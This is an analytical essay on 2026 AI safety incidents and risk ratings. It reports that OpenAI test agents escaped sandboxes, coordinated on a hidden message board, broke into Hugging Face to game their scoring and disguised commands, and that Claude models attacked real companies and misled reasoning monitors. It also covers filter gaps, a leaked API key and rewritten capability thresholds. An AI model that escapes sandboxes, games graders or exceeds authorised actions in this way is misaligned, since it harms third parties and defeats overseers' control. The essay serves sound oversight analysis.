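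### Correcting the old rating as well as the new one

In the August report, Anthropic changed February's rating from "very low" to "low". Zvi's summary gives Anthropic's current rating for biological risk as "low, but not negligible", so the two ratings are now about the same. The table shows how the record would have looked if Anthropic had handled the discovery differently.

| What Anthropic corrects | February rating | August rating | What a reader would probably conclude |
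|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rating | Very low | Very low | Nothing important happened |
| Only the new rating | Very low | Low | The risk rose between February and August |
| Both ratings | Low | Low | The risk was already higher in February than Anthropic thought |

If Anthropic had corrected only the new report, readers would have looked for a cause in the spring or summer, such as the arrival of Mythos Preview. They would also have kept believing that Anthropic's February methods had produced a sound rating. Because Anthropic corrected the earlier rating too, readers know that those methods missed something.

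The correction is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the gap probably caused no extra danger in the real world. A risk rating concerns what could have happened, and the look-back covered only what 50,000 people happened to do. Similarly, the Nimrod's 30 years of flying didn't show that its fuel system was safe.

People relied on the "very low" rating for nearly six months, from 24 February until Anthropic published the correction on 14 August. The lapse in safeguards ended in April, so Anthropic had probably known about it for around four months by then. Its policy didn't require it to publish outside the normal schedule when it found such a lapse. If Anthropic had been required to correct a published rating within 30 days of finding a serious error, readers would have learned of this one in May.

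The security blog called the change a "quiet retroactive downgrade", and most news coverage led with the rise in Anthropic's rating for misalignment, which had a different cause. Someone who opens only the old report can easily miss a correction in a new 186-page report, so the old one also needs a note beside the original rating.

### Why one gap suggests others

By August the filters were running on the feedback platforms, so this gap alone would not have justified a higher rating for the future. Anthropic also said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Zvi thought this was the right thing to worry about, because such mistakes often last a long time and affect many people.

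Some arithmetic shows why duration matters. If new gaps appear at a steady rate, the average number open at any moment is

gaps per year × average duration in years.

Suppose one new gap appears each year, at random. If staff take two months on average to find a gap, the average number open is 1/6, and the chance that at least one is open on a given day is about 15%. If they take eleven months, the average is 11/12 and the chance is about 60%. A developer that discovers one very old gap should therefore raise its estimate of how many others are open, even if it has no reason to think engineers are making mistakes more often.

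This gap lasted the whole time Anthropic was preparing the February report, when staff were reviewing the safeguards more closely than usual, though one case can't show how long gaps typically last. As in the invented filter example, even a small uncovered share of traffic can account for most of the harmful requests that succeed. Zvi suspected that someone who claimed to have beaten Anthropic's filters might well have found a route that avoided them, rather than a clever way to defeat them.

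Other gaps may also be harder to investigate, because the look-back was possible only with the transcripts Anthropic had kept. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, and it has agreed to keep no data for some customers. A 30-day archive would cover only about a tenth of an eleven-month gap, and Anthropic would have to rate the risk for the rest without knowing what people had asked.

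### The contractors and the outside tip

Anthropic learned of the separate incident on the feedback platforms in April 2026 from an outside tip. It confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview.

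The flaw had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of the access and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not obtain the model's weights or customers' data, or enter the company's core networks.

Anthropic took much longer to detect the problem than to respond to it. Ninety minutes is less than half of one percent of two weeks, so responding twice as fast would barely have shortened the contractors' access. The tip revealed that people were using models without permission, which the company's own checks had not reported in several weeks. Without the tip, the access might have continued for much longer.

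The 50,000 people on the feedback platforms were using access that Anthropic had given them, mostly for the work it wanted, whereas the contractors had deliberately gone around a restriction. This shows that some of the vendors' staff were willing to break the rules when they found a way. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Zvi agreed that the contractors were unlikely to have been working on biological weapons, but he would have worried more about distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another.

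### Would the February checks have caught either case?

Anthropic said in February that it was monitoring seven things for its weapons rating, but only one of them had a realistic chance of revealing the missing filters.

| What Anthropic monitored | The missing filters | The contractors' key |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the threat, such as the number of possible attackers | No, because the change was in access | No |
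| Lasting changes in safeguards, through a periodic inventory of models on each platform | Yes, if the inventory had included the feedback platforms | Only if staff had also looked for flaws in the platform |
| Differences between platforms, through identical test questions | No, because the tests ran only on Amazon's and Google's cloud services and Anthropic's own | No |
| Publicly available jailbreaks | No, because nobody needed one | No |
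| Access controls, through a search for reports of leaked keys | No, because the users had proper accounts | Possibly, if someone had reported or advertised the key |
| Whether the filters cover all the dangerous subjects | No, because this tests a filter that is running | No |
| Whether rewards for reporting jailbreaks are high enough | No | No |

Anthropic paid up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak, and more than 100 outside hackers looked for one each month. Their work gave Anthropic good evidence about the strength of its filters. But the hackers tested a version of the model that had the filters, so they could not have discovered that another route to the model had no filters.

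The inventory should have been the right check, but it depended on a complete list of platforms. Even with such a list, the wording "persistent changes in our safeguards" could have misled staff, because the filters on the feedback platforms had been off from the first day and so had not changed. Staff taking an inventory have to compare each platform with what the safety argument requires, not with its state at the last inspection.

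Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring, in which software checks conversations after they take place, because it had not found the results useful enough. The look-back was in effect offline monitoring that started eleven months late. If someone had run it in the first month, even harmless red-teaming transcripts could have exposed the problem by showing that no filter was blocking harmful requests. The red-teamers could see this themselves, but they may not have known that a filter was supposed to block their requests.

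Two fairly easy checks would probably have found the problem. Anthropic could have taken a test question that the filters should always block and sent it through every route to a model, using an ordinary user's account and settings, because a question sent without the internal setting might have met a working filter. It could also have compared the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its filters examined. The platforms averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so the daily totals would have differed by about that amount from the start.

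Neither check would have caught the contractors if their key had given them access to models with working filters. To catch them in that case, Anthropic would have needed to compare the models each key reached with its holder's assigned work.

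## Test environments that were not isolated, July to October 2026

The filters were missing from Anthropic's feedback platforms by mistake, but developers also switch safeguards off on purpose when they test a model's hacking skills. They want to find out what the model could do for an attacker who had got past the safeguards. Testing this way is safe only if the model can't reach real computers. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

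### What OpenAI assumed about its agents

OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's programs can reach. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known weakness and must exploit that weakness to obtain a hidden string of characters. OpenAI assumed that the agents taking this test could not reach the internet or one another.

Both assumptions failed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

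METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could cheat. The agents believed the software would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Many of the agents had unsolvable tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

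The assumption that agents couldn't communicate was false from the start. OpenAI had given them a shared internal service for installing software, and METR understood that its makers had not specifically designed it to keep users apart. The assumption that they couldn't reach the internet may have held in practice until OpenAI trained more capable models. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out through weaknesses that nobody knew about and that earlier models may have lacked the skill to find.

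The two failures were much worse together, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, about one gets out on average. If they can, a single discovery lets them all out. The chance of at least one discovery is

1 − 0.999^1,200,

or about 70%, so the average number that get out is about 840. An assessor who considered the internet connection alone would have underestimated the problem several hundredfold.

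### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with its technical report, admits that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
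| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not discover this until after 19 July |
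| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 July | Another security alert | OpenAI investigated, connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and told Hugging Face |

On 5 July OpenAI had a good opportunity to reassess whether the sandbox could hold models this capable, since agents had already spent weeks looking for ways around the restrictions. Responders instead fixed the weaknesses they had found, which would have been enough if there had been no others. The day after testing resumed, agents escaped again by another route.

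As with the Nimrod's ruptured duct, different people saw the early signs and made the later decisions. The delay may also have changed the models. The model most responsible for the attack was trained while the first message board and the internet access existed. In one of the training runs that contributed to it, the rate at which agents shared data without authorisation rose sharply. A gap in a training environment can therefore make a model more likely to exploit gaps elsewhere.

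OpenAI used software to monitor models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal programming work, but did not run it on these tests. This was a failure of safeguard coverage, much like Anthropic's missing biological filters.

METR's investigation can't confirm most of this history. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not include the incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so the account of missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR said that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the report noted it.

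The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". They found that the agents in about 7% of the transcripts had disguised some of their commands. OpenAI reported that no attempt it had observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be correct if the logs accurately recorded misleading commands. In that case, an intact log is not enough to show what an agent did.

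According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller reviews of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the causes. METR acknowledged that fuller reviews could take months and that a narrower review can give the public basic facts sooner.

### Anthropic's three searches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July.

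In each case, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the connection, and the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the attacks.

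Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Search | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 runs in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet | Three incidents |
| August | A set of transcripts that the July search had missed | The January incident |
| After the August discovery | About 481 million transcripts, including training and many tests unrelated to hacking | The same four incidents, and no others of similar or greater severity |

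Anthropic said it relied on an AI agent for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, so nobody checked those for break-ins. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. As with the feedback platforms, the list of what to check was incomplete, so even careful checking could not catch everything.

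The final search depended much less on knowing which tests had been connected. Its first stage searched all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet use, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that this stage flagged.

This search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. If the search caught only half of such incidents, the chance of finding all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If it caught three quarters, the chance would be about 32%. The search probably catches more than half, but the result doesn't show that it catches nearly all. Anthropic also designed the search after learning what the known incidents looked like, which made them easier to find.

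### A revised explanation

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model acts on aims or reasoning its developer would reject. Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were part of a simulation, and Anthropic assumed it believed this. The company was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real.

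In September Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. Staff had restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real didn't meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When staff restarted the internal research model, it continued the attack in most runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

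Anthropic now blamed recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. The first review had assumed, without testing it, that a model's written reasoning showed why it acted. Publishing quickly was still reasonable, because the victims needed to know, but Anthropic could have described the cause as undecided.

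### The British incident

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. The researchers had given the model internet access on purpose and switched off its cyber safeguards. The institute found no escape from the sandbox and no resulting real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

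In this incident, the institute knew the model was online. The assumption that failed was that a model with internet access would do only what its testers had authorised. The three companies' network arrangements were therefore not the cause. Checking for an open connection before the test would have prevented the incidents in Irregular's environment, but here it would have revealed nothing new. To prevent a repeat, testers would need a model that stays within its authorised limits, or monitoring that can stop it when it doesn't.

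### The eight claims in the August risk report

Anthropic published its new risk report on 14 August, between the first account of its incidents and the revised one. The sabotage rating had become a rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Anthropic defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that nobody prevents.

It divided the main part of this risk by the type of misalignment. Some misalignment is already known. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type, the risk is

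probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

As Zvi points out, this formula is true by definition and is useful only if someone can estimate its terms. Anthropic gave no numbers for them but argued for eight claims about their size. The right-hand column shows what would probably happen to each claim if the first one, about covert capabilities, were false.

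| Claim | If models do have strong covert capabilities |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have them | False |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Weaker, because the known cases might be only the visible ones |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Loses its main support, because a model could hide the signs |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Loses much of its support for the same reason |
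| 5. People would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Loses its main support, because monitors would have to catch at least one attempt |
| 6. They would be somewhat likely to prevent it from pervasive misalignment | Loses most of its support, because nobody would know there was anything to prevent |
| 7. The eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic examined are enough | The list is unaffected, but the case that Anthropic would notice each one is weaker |
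| 8. The risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose is low | Weaker, but it also depends on few people having a motive |

Claims 3 to 6 could still be true if the first were false, but the report would no longer give good reasons to believe them. If they were false, several terms of the formula would also change at once. Suppose pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of occurring and then a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, and people fail to prevent 40% of those catastrophes. The risk is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04%. If models can hide what they are doing, the three figures might be 5%, 30% and 90%, which gives a risk of 1.35%, about 34 times as high, even though no single figure rises more than fivefold.

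Anthropic supported the first claim mainly with its models' poor results in tests of secrecy, as it had for Mythos Preview in April. Zvi thought the claim was probably true for now, but noted that evaluation awareness could undermine this evidence too.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more conservative rating. In the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about models' behaviour in cyber tests.

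There is a good case for raising a rating in this way. An assessor can accept each step of an argument and still suspect that the argument as a whole has missed something. Suppose that the risk is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. An assessor who gives the argument a 1% chance of being unsound should put the risk at about 0.15%. If surprising incidents raise that chance to 10%, the risk becomes

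0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%,

about four times as high, even though the assessor can't say which step is wrong. Waiting for a diagnosis would have left "very low" in place for at least several more weeks. Zvi agreed with the change and would have wanted "low" even if all the claims had seemed convincing.

However, readers can't tell which claim became less certain, what evidence would justify a return to "very low", or whether the rating already accounts for later discoveries. For example, the September analysis made the incidents look worse than Anthropic had thought in July. That could be a reason to raise the rating again, or the August increase may have been meant to allow for findings like this.

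The report may also contain a more specific reason for the change. Anthropic's "very low" conclusion applied only to misalignment that arises by itself and leads to harm by one of the eight listed routes. The eighth claim rated the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low". A total can't be lower than one of its parts, so, as Zvi noted, the overall rating would have been "low" even without the incidents.

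A label alone can also mislead because of a drafting error. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card described the model's alignment risk as "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the main text. Someone who recorded only the summaries would have seen the risk fall in June and rise again in August, although the June change only corrected the summary.

It would have been better to raise the rating and also list how confidence in each claim had changed. The fifth claim, which relied on monitors, was the obvious one to hold with less confidence.

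### Would Anthropic have noticed?

In August Anthropic again argued that a model trying to cause serious harm would give its monitors several chances to detect it, and concluded that staff would probably catch at least one attempt. Zvi replied that the company had not noticed its models' internet access in 141,006 test runs, including three break-ins, until OpenAI's disclosure led it to look.

The figure counts the runs that Anthropic searched as possible cases, not the runs in which Claude went online. The objection is still strong. The problem went unnoticed for about six months, from the earliest known incident in January until the search began in late July. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In four of those runs Claude attacked the same company, which should have given monitors several chances to notice.

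Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that its earlier work on monitoring had missed tests, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is poor at finding rare events. If staff had reviewed a random 1% of transcripts, the chance of including at least one of the seven would have been

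1 − 0.99⁷,

or about 7%. Even a 10% sample would have had only a 52% chance.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, and the models described their actions at length in transcripts that nobody was reading. The incidents therefore don't show that its models can hide from a monitor. They count mainly against the fifth claim, which depends on monitors running in the right places, and much less against the first. Good monitoring of internal programming work could still catch sabotage there.

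A later experiment gives more reason to doubt the first claim. Anthropic gave the transcripts to new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. The monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that the environment was simulated misled them as well. The model could get past this check without a secret plan, just by writing down a mistaken or biased explanation that the monitors accepted.

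### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic announced many changes in August, most of which address a specific assumption that had failed.

| Assumption | OpenAI's change | Anthropic's change |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment is isolated | Stronger sandboxes, with separate layers of network control | Partners should check the connection before every test and have the model try to escape under close supervision |
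| Someone would notice an escape | Monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Software that blocks an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Staff would act on a warning | For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm | The software ends the task before anyone has to decide |
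| Every task has a solution | Training that rewards a model for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken | Partners should confirm that each task can be solved |
| The model knows its limits | Training to stay within the original task and permissions | Every prompt should say which targets and actions are allowed |

Anthropic also asked partners to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

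Both companies suspended some work while they made these changes. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and had resumed them by 31 August. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

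The evidence that the new measures work comes mostly from applying them to past incidents. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new blocking software reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. These results are useful, but both companies knew what they were looking for, and OpenAI had specifically improved its monitor's ability to find this kind of behaviour. An alert helps only if staff respond properly. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so the 30-minute rule may matter as much as the better monitor.

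Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulation based on the incidents. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still far too high to rely on the models to restrain themselves. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

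Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. The new checks are meant to find such mistakes before they cause harm.

A more direct test would be to leave a harmless connection open on purpose and measure how long staff take to notice it. OpenAI plans similar automated checks that regularly test whether its controls are working. In August it was still developing the tools to run these checks continuously.

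## Rewritten thresholds and outside checks, July to December 2026

A developer decides how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger controls, even if automated checks can show whether those controls work. In the three months before its August report, Anthropic rewrote its capability thresholds for two of the four risks it rates. It changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026 and the one for automated AI research on 8 July.

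### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

In April, a model would have crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" threat actors make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons.

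| | April 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Helps significantly | Takes the place of one of a few hundred leading specialists, from design to dissemination |
| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
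| Compared with | Not stated | What the team could do with the best AI models of 2023 |

The new threshold is harder to reach in one respect, because a model can give significant help without replacing a leading specialist. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of making a weapon without help, a 10% chance with a model and a 30% chance with a leading specialist. Most people would call the model's fivefold increase significant help, but it doesn't meet the new threshold. If ten such teams tried with the model, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.2 to 1 without any model crossing the threshold.

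In another respect the new threshold is easier to reach, because it includes weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, which the April wording left out. The comparison with 2023 is also an improvement, because a fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as assessors get used to better models.

Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". This is plausible, because "significantly" is vague and even a good textbook might qualify. But the change affected how readers would understand the August report, in which, according to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the April wording, that possible uplift would have raised the question of whether the models had already met the threshold, though the answer would also have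 depended on the scale of the possible damage.

### Two ways to measure a doubling

A model crosses the threshold for automated research if either of two conditions holds. The first, which didn't change between April and July, is that the model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress becomes twice as fast, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with AI doing the research. Anthropic defines "twice as fast" as two normal years' progress in one year, so if a normal year multiplies effective compute by nine, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

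In April, Anthropic would have compared the pace with what it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. Since July, the pace must also be double the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

Suppose that before AI began to help, progress on some index peaked at 10 points a year. New ideas have since become harder to find, so people would now manage only 6 points a year without AI, but with it they manage 12. This meets the April test because it is double the rate without AI, but it fails the July test, which requires 20, double the earlier peak.

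Anthropic cited this kind of case as its reason for the change. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may well continue at the same rate, but the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic, self-reinforcing acceleration. The company admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize", and the July wording was its third in under five months.

The reason is good, and the added condition is easier to check than the original, because a company can look up how fast progress used to be but can't observe how fast it would be without AI. However, Anthropic kept the old condition, so the July test requires both. Many rates of progress that would have met the April test would therefore fail the July one.

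### Correction or convenience?

Zvi Mowshowitz found the new wording on automated research harder to understand but acceptable. He was more worried about the weapons threshold, because a model might make weapons easier to develop without replacing a specialist.

Zvi objected more broadly to developers changing thresholds as models approach them. The original if-then policies were meant to settle a developer's response in advance. A company in a hurry to release a model will easily find reasons why a case shouldn't count, so a commitment is most useful when the company would prefer to ignore it. Zvi now takes such policies seriously but not literally. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to respond to an obviously dangerous model even if it crosses no threshold.

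Mowshowitz also conceded the other side's strongest point, that a company that can never loosen a rule has to avoid making strict ones. According to his *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the year's policy changes as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz answers that companies should sometimes change their rules but should need much better reasons than they do now, especially when a decision is pending, and should accept some real disadvantages from rules they have come to think are mistaken.

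Outsiders can check several things that help show whether a company changed a rule to correct it or for its own convenience, though they can't observe the company's motives.

| Test | Novel weapons, 26 May | Automated research, 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Was a model already close to the old threshold? | Probably, since Anthropic thought by August that its models might give significant uplift | Probably, since AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster by August, though by its account not yet twice as fast |
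| Is the stated reason specific enough to dispute? | No | Yes |
| Does the change also make the threshold easier to reach in some cases? | Yes, for weapons about as damaging as COVID-19 | No |

The results are mixed for both changes, and the timing counts against both. The best additional test is whether the company publishes the result under both the old and new wording. Anthropic's statement about uplift comes close to this for weapons. For automated research, the company would have to publish an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. A company could also apply a looser threshold only to models it hasn't yet started to train. This would let it correct a bad rule without benefiting from the correction on the model it was about to release.

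### Rating automated research without useful tests

By 2026, Anthropic's tests could no longer do much to show whether a model met the threshold for automated research, however it was worded. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, METR explained that models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, scoring too high for the tests to measure further gains. Anthropic therefore based its rating mainly on the survey of 16 staff.

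A survey of 16 people is weak evidence even if everyone agrees. If they were a random sample, all 16 could still agree when about 17% of all staff disagreed. They were also colleagues who saw much the same results, so if one was wrong about the model's limits, the others probably were too.

For August, Anthropic had a harder test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that people at Anthropic have already solved. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview diagnoses reliably. Zvi lists the scores.

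| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 (internal only) | 62.8% |
| Level at which Anthropic thinks a model could replace its research staff | 85% |

Model 2's score was about a quarter of the way from Mythos Preview's to 85%. But on Anthropic's general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Zvi equates to about a month of progress. A reader could conclude from the first measure that Anthropic was nearing full automation and from the second that little had changed. The 85% level is a judgement, because no model has yet replaced the staff and the score needed to do so is unknown.

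Anthropic also relied on interviews, in which some engineers said models might fully replace junior staff within several months. Its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one person. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company kept its rating for automated research but was noticeably less confident in it.

### METR's November review

METR examined the same question with far more data than was public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic treats as an early warning.

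Both conclusions can be true because the threshold is well short of the outcome that Anthropic fears most. According to Zvi, Anthropic is most concerned about a year in which effective compute grows by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase, a thousandfold increase is about 3.1 times the normal pace, because

log 1,000 / log 9 ≈ 3.1.

A threshold of twice the normal pace therefore leaves some margin, but not a large one.

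*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, which gave different impressions of how close AI was to doubling the speed of the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3.

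METR also published a companion study of Anthropic's pace of progress up to October. Its central estimate was roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The result depends heavily on models that Anthropic hasn't released. From public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at the old rate.

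Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), arguing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Anthropic had stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra was judging the position in autumn, whereas METR's review concerned July, so Anthropic's August statement could have been correct when it was made and out of date by November.

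Cotra also gives a reason to doubt that the threshold provides an early warning. Suppose progress in training methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computation for experiments. If researchers work *s* times as fast and computation stays the same, progress becomes √*s* times as fast. Researchers would have to work four times as fast to double the pace of progress, and nine times as fast to triple it. Cotra thinks the current speed-up may be around tenfold but is very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. If this is roughly right, AI can transform how researchers work well before the overall pace doubles.

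The range of 1.3 to 3 includes two, so no one can show whether the pace is above or below it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, that uncertainty would have been enough to require stronger safeguards. The current threshold applies only if Anthropic determines that a model has met it, so the same uncertainty can lead to no change.

The determination also affects outside review, because the policy requires a full external review when a risk report covers a model over this threshold and Anthropic has redacted information that readers need to judge the conclusions. The reviewer would receive everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. In July, Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach, which also postponed when it would have to commission such a review.

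### What METR saw and what readers saw

METR separately reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because it relied solely on the internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

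| | Misalignment, 20 October | Automated research, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | A majority of the evidence that METR found most informative in the companion study |

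In October, METR published all of its reasoning but had little to check the report against. In November, it could check much more, including training data, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, but could publish only part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

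This is a serious reason, because giving competitors the same methods could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But the redacted evidence also bears on whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold that had consequences for the company, so Anthropic had an interest in the answer. METR's terms helped somewhat by letting it tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

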